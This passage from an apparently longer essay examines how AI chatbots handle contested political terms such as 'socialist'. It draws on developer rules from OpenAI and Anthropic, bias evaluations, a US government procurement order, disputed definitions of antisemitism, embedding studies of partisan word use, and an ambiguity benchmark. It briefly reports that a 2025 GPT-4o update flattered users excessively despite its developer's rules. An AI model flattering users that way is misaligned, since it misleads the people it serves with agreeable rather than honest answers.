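An approved answer about taxing the wealthy is less successful. It mentions that some supporters think higher taxes promote fairness because rich people can afford to contribute more, but the only opposing arguments it gives are about investment, growth and tax havens. Many opponents also appeal to fairness, meaning that everyone should pay the same rate or keep what they earn. The answer attributes its claims properly and its tone is mild, but it uses "fairness" only in the supporters' sense.

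The same version of the Spec had a separate rule for unclear requests, under which the model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, and usually attempt an answer. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to help if the user meant another one. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", which could be a baseball team in San Francisco or Japan or an American football team in New York, the model should ask which one or cover them all. It may guess San Francisco only if it has a reason to, such as a record that the user is a fan.

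"Is Denmark socialist?" seems closer to the Giants example than to the Rochester one, because neither sense of "socialist" is the obvious default. So under OpenAI's rules, the model would ask which sense the user means or give both answers. The rules required neutral wording but not a single definition.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec several times. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. When a premise contains a contested term, the model may have to choose a meaning before it can tell whether the premise is false. "When did Denmark become socialist?" has a false premise if "socialist" refers to state ownership, but a defensible one if it refers to a large welfare state.

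On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* made a larger revision, reorganizing the document around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the revision drops most of the style rules, and that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that the model should not guess which viewpoint the user would prefer and adopt it.

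Yet under the revision, models should also pay more attention to context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model given an ambiguous request should cover every possibility if it can, and seek clarification where needed.

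The model may use context to work out what a user is asking, but not to decide which side to take. That distinction works for "liberal", where an Australian city in the conversation only indicates which country's politics the question is about. It works less well for "socialist", because if the model adopts the welfare-state sense because a user admires Denmark, it interprets the question but also takes that user's side in an argument about how to use the word.

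Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants from Claude on political topics, including preferring neutral terminology to politically loaded terminology "where possible". Claude should also describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize, and avoid volunteering political opinions. On its own site, Anthropic includes these rules in the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, but companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow them. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 keeps the preference for neutral terms but doesn't adopt fixed definitions. It states that words like "good" and "ethical" have their ordinary meanings there, whatever those are.

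Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for answering so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. This wording uses "liberal" in the American sense without saying so. In Australia, the Liberal Party is the main centre-right party, so a model could avoid sounding conservative or Liberal and still favour the Labor Party.

Other developers have said less about word choice. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That year, xAI published instructions for Grok to take a non-partisan, truth-seeking viewpoint on political questions. Both aims concern opinions, and a model could meet either one while using a contested term in only one sense without saying which.

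### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic checks Claude's even-handedness by giving a model two requests on the same issue from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies. The November 2025 version used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses on three criteria:

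- Even-handedness: whether both requests got similarly deep, engaged and well-supported responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether the response acknowledged the other side, for example with a qualification or counterargument.
- Refusals: whether the model declined to help.

On even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Also, the Claude models ran with instructions that included the rules on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system instructions. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones.

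Using a Claude model as the grader doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

None of the three criteria concerns what words mean. If one user asks for an essay arguing that socialism has worked in Denmark and another asks for one arguing that it has failed there, a model could write two equally thorough essays that both assume Denmark is socialist, and get full marks for even-handedness. Someone who uses "socialism" to mean state ownership would think both essays rest on a mistake. The test also doesn't score loaded wording directly, though a grader might notice it when one essay is much more persuasive than the other. Anthropic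 acknowledges that other measures of bias could give quite different results.

A tester could probably adapt the method by asking each factual question twice, once in the style of a democratic socialist and once in the style of a free-market conservative, and having the grader write down the definition each answer relies on. The definitions should match if the model follows the fourth approach. If the model instead infers which sense each user means, the definitions can differ as long as the answers state them.

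### Whether models follow the rules

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their own developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, although the company's Model Spec prohibited such flattery.

OpenAI has run its own audit, using test scenarios that cover the whole Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These averages combine safety, honesty, tone and other areas, so a model could score 89% and still regularly break the rule on subjective terms. When OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it again admitted that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

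OpenAI has some evidence on whether the public wants these rules. It compared people's preferences between responses with those of a model applying the Spec, and the two matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, but political content was one of the areas with gaps. Perhaps people like objectivity as a principle but disagree about which answers are objective.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

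In the United States, neutrality is also a condition for selling language models to the federal government. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which the order defines as being a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

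In December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts, get documents from the vendor that explain the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, vendors can show how they comply by disclosing information such as their system instructions and specifications, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's internal parameters where possible.

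The order's exception for judgements that users can readily see fits the fourth approach well. A model that answers "I'm using 'socialist' to mean state ownership" shows users which definition it chose, which a bare "no" would not do. This is only a plausible reading, because the exception doesn't mention definitions.

But the order itself depends on contested terms. It uses "woke" in its title and never defines it. It does explain what DEI means for AI, and includes in that explanation both suppressing facts about race or sex and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Supporters can point out that the problem was real, since Google's Gemini had produced pictures of racially diverse Founding Fathers in 2024. Critics can reply that many social scientists study unconscious bias and systemic racism as ordinary research topics, and that a rule treating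 these concepts as dogma takes a side. Many transgender people also consider the word "transgenderism" hostile, so a model that followed OpenAI's rule on subjective terms would probably use it only in quotation.

### What neutral wording can't settle

Rules on loaded words work best when a model has to choose between two labels for the same thing. For example, it can call the American tax on inheritances the "estate tax", its legal name, rather than the "death tax", the term opponents prefer.

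The model can't use such rules to work out what a user means by "socialist", because the user chose that word. It could apply the banned-word test to its own answer, avoiding the label and describing Denmark as a country with mostly private industry, high taxes and a large welfare state. That description is accurate, and users can apply their own definitions to it. But they also have to work out why the model didn't answer the question, and some will find the response evasive.

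Sometimes the model can't avoid the label. If a user asks for a list of socialist countries, the model has to include Denmark or leave it out. It faces the same choice with each article if a researcher asks it to sort 10,000 newspaper articles by whether they advocate socialism. A stated definition is clearly best for the researcher's task, because the model has to judge every article the same way and other people need to know what was counted. The researcher should choose the definition, though, since it depends on what the study is for.

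### When the official definition is disputed

People argue about official definitions too, so using one may not relieve the model of having to choose. Antisemitism is a well-documented case. In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition that describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Most of the eleven examples that follow mention Israel. One is denying Jews their right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Another is holding Israel to standards not expected of other democracies. Under the definition, such things could be antisemitic, depending on the overall context, but criticism of Israel like that levelled at any other country is not.

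Dozens of governments have adopted the definition, including those of the United States, Britain and Germany, and many large Jewish organizations support it. They argue that hostility to Jews now often takes the form of hostility to Israel, and that police forces and universities without a written standard have failed to recognize it. They also point to the qualifications in the text, which allow ordinary political criticism.

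Critics say that institutions ignore these qualifications and use the examples to punish speech about Israel. Kenneth Stern led the drafting of the earlier text on which the definition is based. He intended it mainly for collecting data and has opposed using it to police speech at universities. In 2021 a group of about 200 scholars published a rival, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". The declaration says that neither opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism nor boycotting Israel is antisemitic in itself, but that denying Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish as Jews is antisemitic. Its opponents reply that it excuses much of the hostility Jews face and lacks the IHRA definition's official standing.

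A developer could defend using the IHRA definition for every user as the most official one available, or the Jerusalem Declaration as the work of scholars of the subject. Either choice would be consistent, but it would look partisan to many people. Stating the definition helps because the user can see where the answer comes from, but one side's text would still be the default in millions of conversations. If every developer chose the same text, the result would be the monoculture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about.

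The user's purpose sometimes determines which definition to use. An American university administrator who asks how federal officials assess complaints of antisemitism needs the IHRA definition, since a 2019 executive order told agencies to consider it when enforcing civil rights law. Giving that definition reports the rule without endorsing it. A student who asks whether boycotting Israel is antisemitic hasn't asked about a rule, so the model would do better to explain that the Jerusalem Declaration says a boycott isn't antisemitic in itself, and that the IHRA text doesn't mention boycotts, though many of its supporters consider them a double standard. If the same student asks about the claim that Jews secretly control the banks, the model can simply say that it is antisemitic, because it is under both definitions.

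## Do communities differ in meaning or in opinion?

A chatbot can ask which sense of a word the user intends, list the possible senses, infer one, or state the one it is using. All four approaches assume that people who use a word differently mean different things by it, but sometimes they may only hold different opinions. If Democrats and Republicans both take "socialism" to mean state ownership and disagree about whether it works, the word doesn't need clarifying. Asking what the user means would waste their time and make a policy dispute look like a misunderstanding about a word.

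Differences in meaning and differences in opinion are hard to tell apart in what people write, because opinions also affect the words around a term. Someone who dislikes socialism uses the word near "failed" and "tyranny", while someone who likes it uses it near "fair" and "healthcare", even if both define it the same way. Most large studies of how communities use words measure these surrounding words. They can show that two communities use a word differently, but showing why usually takes other evidence.

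### How word embeddings compare communities

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. A program such as word2vec starts with random numbers for each word, then processes a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until they are good at predicting which words appear nearby. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, as "cat" and "dog" do because both appear near "fed" and "fur". Embeddings often have 50 to 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

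The numbers work like the coordinates of an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, we multiply the matching coordinates, add the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. If "socialist" is at (1, 0) in one community's writing and at (0.6, 0.8) in another's, both arrows have length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Semantic divergence is 1 minus this number, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the arrows pointed the same way and 1 if they were at right angles. Despite its name, semantic divergence measures a difference in the words that appear around a term, and a difference in meaning is only one possible cause.

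The comparison makes sense only if both arrows use the same axes. Because training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same text can produce the same pattern of words, but rotated. "Bread" might be at (1, 0) after one run and (0, 1) after the other, a divergence of 1, even though the word is used the same way in both.

One way to compare how two communities use words is to train a separate space of word vectors for each community and then rotate one space to fit the other. Researchers choose anchor words that both communities should use alike, then find the orthogonal matrix *W* (*W*ᵀ*W* = *I*) that minimizes the sum of ‖*x*ᵢ*W* − *y*ᵢ‖², where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the positions of anchor *i* in the two spaces. Such a matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it preserves every length and angle within the space. If the communities use the anchors differently, the fit will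 be off for every other word too.

The other solution is to tag each word by community and train one space on all the text. "Patriot" becomes "patriot_R" in right-wing writing and "patriot_D" in left-wing writing, and the program treats them as two words. Both versions are in the same space from the start, so no rotation is needed.

### Translating between audiences

In *We Don't Speak the Same Language* (2020), KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues treated the audiences of American news channels as speakers of different languages. They collected 86.6 million comments by 6.5 million users on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network, and assigned users to CNN or Fox by which channel they commented on more. They trained a separate word-vector space for each audience and aligned the spaces using very common words such as "the" and "of" as anchors. To translate a word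 from CNN English into Fox English, they moved its vector into the Fox space and took the nearest word there.

As expected, most words translated as themselves. Of the 5,000 most common words in 2020, 90.2% did so from CNN to Fox and 94.2% from CNN to MSNBC. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues call the rest misaligned pairs. Since 5.8% of words changed even between CNN and MSNBC, whose audiences are closer politically, much of the 9.8% between CNN and Fox may have little to do with the political divide. In a random sample of 100 misaligned pairs, 23 were near-synonyms such as "allegations" and "accusations", and 3 were misspellings.

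Some of the other pairs are two names for the same thing. "Pelosi" in CNN comments matched "pelousy" in Fox comments, and both refer to Nancy Pelosi. The more striking pairs refer to different things, with "democrats" translated as "republicans" and "kkk" as "blm" (Black Lives Matter).

Some people commenting on CNN's videos called Republicans traitors and Democrats patriots, while some on Fox's videos wrote nearly the same sentences with the parties swapped. The program compares words only by their neighbouring words, so it matches CNN's "democrats" with Fox's "republicans". But both audiences would agree on which party Nancy Pelosi belongs to. A Fox viewer who reads that Democrats are patriots understands the sentence and disagrees with it. Both audiences use the party names with the same meaning, so a chatbot has no reason to ask what a user means by "Democrats".

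"Socialist" is harder to interpret. It translated from CNN to Fox as "capitalist", presumably because each audience defends one system and attacks the other. That would happen even if everyone defined socialism as state ownership, but it could also happen if the CNN commenters were defending the welfare state and the Fox commenters were attacking state ownership. The translation therefore doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about one economic system or use the word for two different ones.

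### Political words on Reddit

In *When Words Divide* (August 2026), Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich used tagging to follow American political forums on Reddit from 2008 to 2023. They compared two left-wing forums with two right-wing ones, using 850 words that were more typical of these forums than of general writing. For each of 11 periods, they trained one embedding space and measured how far apart the left-wing and right-wing versions of each word were.

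These examples come from the whole period taken together:

| Word | Divergence | Some nearby words, right-wing forums | Some nearby words, left-wing forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| radicals | 0.424 | leftists, marxists, communists | reactionaries, populists, antifascists |
| lockdown | 0.367 | mandates, curfews, draconian | distancing, precautions, hospitalizations |
| reparations | 0.353 | recompense, redistribution, refund | colonialism, abolition, segregationists |
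| wars | 0.143 | iraq, afghanistan, quagmires | iraq, libya, unwinnable |

None of these words clearly has two senses. "Radicals" could mean people with extreme political views in all four forums, with each side thinking of different people. "Lockdown" surely refers to the same pandemic policy for everyone, though one side writes about government restrictions and the other about public health. If a user asks whether lockdowns saved lives, the chatbot can look at the evidence without first finding out which forum's vocabulary the user shares.

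Divergence rose significantly over time for 119 words and fell significantly for only 5. Yitzchak and colleagues counted a trend as significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. Even if they had tested all 850 words, chance would account for only about 21 rises and 21 falls, so the 119 rises are hard to dismiss as luck. The 5 falls are fewer than chance would suggest, which probably means that something was increasing the divergence of most of the words. Political polarization or a change in the data could do that.

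The right-wing forums supplied about ten times as much text as the left-wing ones, 78 million words against 8 million, and both supplied very little in the early years. Embeddings from small amounts of text are unreliable, and the error can change as the amount of text grows. Yitzchak and colleagues say that their results hold despite the imbalance. A direct check would be to assign the left and right tags at random within each period and see whether divergence still rises.

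Tagging can also inflate the scores. Yitzchak and colleagues seem to have tagged all 850 words in the same training run. If so, "conservative_R" could appear near "election_R" but never near "election_D", and two communities that used words identically would look somewhat different because the tags gave their words different neighbours. This matters most for words that often appear near other political words.

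Yitzchak and colleagues sorted most of the words into 37 groups, and divergence between left-wing and right-wing Redditors rose significantly in 8 of them. Of these 8, one consists of ideological terms, including "socialist", "capitalism", "conservative" and "liberal", and another includes "woke". Groups about government offices and insults showed no clear trend. So the two communities probably use several contested terms in increasingly different contexts, though this doesn't show that they define them differently.

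### When people read the examples

Karjus and Cuskley (2023), in *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, checked some of their embedding results by hand. They collected about 1.5 million tweets from 2021 by nearly 11,000 Americans, grouped by whether they followed only left-leaning or only right-leaning news outlets. They trained and aligned two embedding spaces, then chose eight words, phrases and emoji that seemed to diverge between the groups: "woke", "lit", "vet", "energy", "wake up", and the laughing, crying and vomiting faces.

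The researchers then read 320 pairs of tweets and rated how similar the target word's meaning was in each pair, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. Half the pairs combined a left-wing tweet with a right-wing one. The other half paired tweets from the same side, which shows how much a word's meaning varies within one community. Without that baseline, a word that is ambiguous for everyone would seem to differ in meaning between left and right.

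Suppose that people on the left use "vet" to mean a veterinarian 70% of the time and a military veteran 30% of the time, and that people on the right do the reverse. Two random uses from the same side then have the same meaning 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two from opposite sides 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If each side used only one meaning and the other side never used it, the figures would be 100% and 0%. If both sides had the same mix, the two figures would be equal.

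An embedding can't make this distinction as easily because it blends a word's senses into one vector. If the veterinarian sense is at (1, 0) and the veteran sense is at (0, 1), the left's "vet" is roughly at (0.7, 0.3) and the right's is roughly at (0.3, 0.7). Their divergence is about 0.28, even though both sides know and use both senses.

"Vet" did turn out this way in the tweets. Karjus and Cuskley also found that "lit" and "woke" differed in sense between the two sides, but only in how often each side used the same senses. "Lit" can describe a light or something exciting. None of the eight targets had one meaning on the left and an unrelated one on the right. The emoji had fairly similar functions on both sides and seemed to differ mainly in context.

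The result for "woke" is less relevant to political disputes than it sounds. Karjus and Cuskley report that the left used the word both for waking up and for being alert to prejudice, so part of the difference comes from uncontroversial sentences like "I woke at six". It would be more useful to know whether the political adjective means "alert to injustice" to one side and "intolerant about identity" to the other, but the published ratings don't separate the adjective from the verb.

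The embeddings and the human ratings ranked the differences across the eight targets in nearly opposite orders (correlation −0.9). Karjus and Cuskley attribute this mostly to the emoji. Eight targets are too few to judge the method, especially as they all came from the divergent end of the vocabulary, but a high divergence score is weak evidence of a difference in sense until somebody reads the examples.

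### Separating attitude from reference

Researchers have also tried to remove attitudes from the embeddings. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) split each vector into one for denotation, meaning what a phrase refers to, and one for connotation. In their main experiments on congressional speeches, they trained one network to keep information about the bill or topic under debate while removing any sign of the speaker's party. They trained a second network to do the reverse. The two outputs together also had to be enough to rebuild the original vector, so that the networks couldn't discard most of the meaning.

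This worked well for some pairs. The original vectors for "estate tax" and "death tax" had a cosine similarity of 0.89. With labels for the topic of debate, the similarity rose to 0.97 in the denotation space and fell to 0.05 in the connotation space. But with the same labels, the similarity between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" changed in the wrong direction in both spaces, falling in the denotation space and rising in the connotation space. It changed in the right direction in a version that used no labels for denotation.

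Webson and colleagues also built a search engine on the denotation vectors. For queries with right-wing wording, right-leaning news sources supplied 57% of the original results, while the new results were almost evenly balanced between left and right. But in a check of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%, so removing partisanship seems to have removed much of the meaning as well.

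This approach wouldn't show what people mean by "socialist". Webson and colleagues define connotation as whatever reveals the speaker's party. If Republicans used "socialist" for state ownership and Democrats used it for the welfare state, that difference would reveal the speaker's party, so the method would treat it as connotation. The method also gives each phrase a single vector for both parties, so it can detect when different phrases refer to the same thing but can't represent a phrase that means something different to each party.

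*Dialectograms* (Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dialectogram, a chart of how two communities' uses of a word differ. The researchers subtract one community's vector for the word from the other's and look for words that lie along the difference. With the vectors from the earlier example, the difference is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). Words that point in roughly this direction are typical of the first community's use of "socialist", and words that point the opposite way are typical of the second community's use. The researchers do this in both communities' spaces, so the chart also shows where the communities disagree about which use a word belongs with.

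They compared the Reddit forums r/Republican and r/Democrats from 2011 to 2022. The charts revealed several different kinds of difference:

- For "republican", r/Republican's typical words were about candidates, such as "hopeful" and "misunderstood", and r/Democrats' were abusive, such as "filth" and "treasonous". This is a difference in attitude.
- "Settlement" could mean an inhabited place or a legal agreement. Both forums used both senses, in different proportions.
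- "Suppression" went with gerrymandering in r/Democrats and with censorship in r/Republican. Both forums probably meant preventing people from doing something, but they were worried about different things.
- "Juvenile" went with arrest and violence in r/Republican, and with reform and the justice system in r/Democrats, which looks like a disagreement about policy.

Cosine distance (the same measure as semantic divergence) tended to pick out words with several senses and rare words, with a correlation of −0.51 with word frequency. Enggaard and colleagues therefore propose another measure, "sense separation", which is high when the words that often accompany a term only in one forum fall on the opposite side of the chart from those that often accompany it only in the other. Frequency affected this measure much less. But the 25 words with the highest sense separation include "biden", "she" and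 "he", which don't have separate Democratic and Republican senses. "Liberal" is also on the list, and could be there because its meaning differs between the forums or because r/Republican users use it as an insult.

The forums also exist for different purposes. The stated aim of r/Democrats is to get Democrats elected, while r/Republican describes itself as a place to discuss issues. Across all words, typical uses on r/Democrats were more often about elections and courts, while those on r/Republican were more often about subjects such as immigration, spending and the police. Yitzchak and colleagues used both forums, so some of the divergence they measured may come from these different purposes. Two people can define "voter" the same way and still write very different sentences about voters if one is organizing a campaign and the other is discussing immigration.

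### How much individuals differ

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans to compare either animals or politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice, all about one animal or politician, and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers grouped people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency, and estimated how many groups they had missed, using a method from ecology for counting species.

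"Latent Diversity in Human Concepts" (Marti et al., 2023) concludes that even common concepts have at least 10 to 30 variants. The chance that two random people had the same variant ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, another 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of variants was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but there was no such agreement about whether they are graceful.

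A chatbot would not need to clarify which of these variants a user has in mind. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches. The "political" concepts were all named people, such as Joe Biden and Ronald Reagan, and everyone was thinking about the same Biden. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that on some theories of concepts, the features people associate with a person or thing are part of what its name means. But those theories turn almost any difference of opinion into a difference of meaning, so they don't help a chatbot decide when to ask a question. A narrower test is whether people who agreed on the facts would still apply the word to different things.

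The experiment also showed that people are poor at noticing when others see things differently. Participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. On most questions they guessed about two-thirds, even when hardly anyone agreed with them, and they guessed higher only when agreement was in fact very high. If people assume this much agreement about finches, they will probably seldom think to tell a chatbot which sense of "socialist" they mean.

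Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) argue in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that ordinary writing mixes what people mean with the setting they are writing in. They therefore gave 125 people the same prompt, asking them to define nine everyday things in 100 to 150 characters each: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. A model turned each definition into a vector. The researchers then measured "sharedness" on a scale where two identical vectors score 1 and two with a cosine similarity of 0.6 score 0.8. Scores ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket".

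Some participants' definitions were consistently closer to or further from everyone else's, and this accounted for between 65% and 73% of the variation in distances between people's definitions. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as evidence that individuals have distinctive concepts. But an unusual writing style would also place a person's definitions far from everyone else's, and Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that it is unclear what drives the differences between vectors.

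They also tested whether a person's definition predicts how they use the word. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". They picked the one closer to their own definition 63.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another participant's definition predicted their choices almost as well, at 60.6%. Both an oak and an orchid are plants, so this result is weaker evidence about cases where people disagree on whether a word applies at all. Still, a chatbot that needs to know what a user means by "socialist" may learn more by asking whether a welfare state with private industry counts than by asking for a definition.

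*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, covers 7,619 nouns. It uses an existing collection of word associations, in which people gave the first three words that came to mind. People's associations were slightly more similar for concrete words than for abstract ones, with a correlation of 0.17. That fits the idea that people can correct each other's use of "jacket" by pointing at one, which is harder with "equality". But the correlation is small, and associations reflect attitudes and memories as well as meaning.

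Durstewitz also tested 25 social and political words and found that people further apart in age gave less similar associations for 10 of them, including "ethnicity", "education" and "society". The link with age was weak, with the strongest correlation about 0.2. Age would therefore be a poor guide to what someone means by these words, as political party is for "socialism".

Durstewitz asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for associations with 25 sensitive words, 20 times each. Its responses varied less than a third as much as people's, partly because asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. For 22 of the words, the model's responses were on average closer to people's than people's were to each other. A model like this may give associations that seem reasonable to most users but give them little idea of how much people differ.

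### Meaning across languages

Comparing languages shows how meanings differ when politics isn't the main cause. In 2020 Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan used embeddings to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they checked whether its closest neighbours in one language were translations of its closest neighbours in another. Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and man-made objects matched much less well. Languages whose speakers had similar cultures, lived near each other or shared a linguistic history tended to match better.

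Number words probably match well because they have strict relations to each other, since seven has to come between six and eight in every language. "Equality" and "freedom" have no such structure, so one might expect them to vary more. But the method still compares the contexts in which words appear, and people in a fishing village and a desert town may talk about fish very differently without disagreeing on which animals are fish.

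### Which words differ in sense

The clearest differences in meaning come from national varieties of English. An Australian and an American can agree on every policy of a centre-right party and still differ on whether to call its supporters "liberals". Professional vocabularies create similar differences. A lawyer who calls a company a "person" doesn't disagree with someone who says it isn't a person in the everyday sense. In these cases a speaker can learn the other community's meaning without changing any opinion, which is good evidence that the difference is in meaning.

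Words like "vet", "lit" and "settlement" also have distinct senses, but the whole population shares them, and political groups differ only in how often they use each one. The rest of the sentence usually makes the intended sense clear. If a user asks a chatbot about a "vet", a mention of a sick cat is much better evidence of the meaning than the user's politics, which might shift the odds slightly.

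Names of parties, politicians and movements mostly mean the same thing across communities, even though they produce some of the largest differences in embeddings. Communities also seem to use words such as "lockdown" and "suppression" for the same thing, but they emphasize different consequences or examples of it.

Ideological labels are the uncertain cases, and they include most of the terms that cause problems for chatbots. For "socialist", the best evidence of a difference in meaning comes from polls that ask people to classify examples. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about whether public libraries are socialist still agree about what libraries do. However, people's feelings about socialism may also have influenced their answers, and a poll can't separate that influence from a difference in meaning. For "woke" and "equality", the embedding studies and ratings don't establish whether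 communities differ in meaning or in opinion.

### A test for sense

A better test would vary how attractive a country is while keeping its economic system the same. Researchers could describe four invented countries and ask people from each community whether each country is "socialist". Two would have state-owned industry and little welfare, and two would have private industry and a large welfare state. In each pair, one country would be rich and pleasant, and the other poor and unpleasant. Researchers would separately ask whether people approve of each system.

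The table shows three possible results of such a test, using invented numbers. The first number in each pair is the percentage of left-wing participants who call the country socialist, and the second is the percentage of right-wing participants who do.

| Invented country | Only opinions differ | Senses differ | The right uses the word as an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| State industry, pleasant | 90 / 90 | 30 / 90 | 90 / 40 |
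| State industry, unpleasant | 90 / 90 | 30 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Welfare state, pleasant | 20 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 10 |
| Welfare state, unpleasant | 20 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 70 |

If only opinions differ, both groups apply the word to the same countries but disagree about whether they approve of them. If the senses differ, the groups apply it to different countries, regardless of how pleasant those countries are. If one group uses the word as an insult, its answers depend on whether the country is unpleasant, which suggests a difference in connotation. Like the banned-word test, this method requires people to describe the facts without the disputed word, but it also checks whether they still apply the word differently once they accept the same facts.

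Real results would be messier, because people in the same group can use a term in different senses and some people answer polls to support their side. Using invented countries should help with the second problem, since nobody is loyal to them. Researchers could also check whether the answers match people's ordinary writing. They could rate pairs of real sentences, as Karjus and Cuskley did, after choosing sentences on the same topic from both sides and excluding unrelated uses, such as "woke" as a verb. Rating enough pairs by hand is slow, and in 2023 GPT-4's ratings correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with those of the two researchers. Current models are far more capable and might be able to do most of the rating, with people checking a sample.

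A chatbot can use the same idea in a single conversation by considering, before it asks what a user means, whether two people who agreed on the relevant facts could still answer the question differently. They could for "Is Denmark socialist?" For "Are Democrats ruining the economy?", they would still disagree about what counts as ruining it, but not about who the Democrats are. Asking what the user means by "Democrats" would therefore not help answer the question, but figures on jobs and prices might.

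## Do models notice contested terms and find the intended sense?

A chatbot has to notice that "socialist" has more than one sense before it can ask which one a user means or explain the competing senses. If it infers the user's sense instead, it also has to pick the right one. Only a model that uses the same definition for everyone can do without these skills. Researchers have tested models on many kinds of ambiguity, but apparently not on contested terms.

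### Recognizing ambiguity without acting on it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions with notes on how people could read each one. The test set had 425 questions with a single reading and 575 ambiguous ones, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. AmbigQA also includes rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each meant to have only one reading.

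The models answered the questions and separately judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model then sorted the responses by whether they contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

Without the passages, nine of the ten models recognized between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when answering the same questions, no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and seven asked less than 1% of the time. Most models gave an answer in over 95% of cases. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Adding the passages made answers more accurate, but lowered the highest rate of asking for clarification to 2.4%.

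The models knew less than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. These percentages are for five of the models, without passages:

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
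| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
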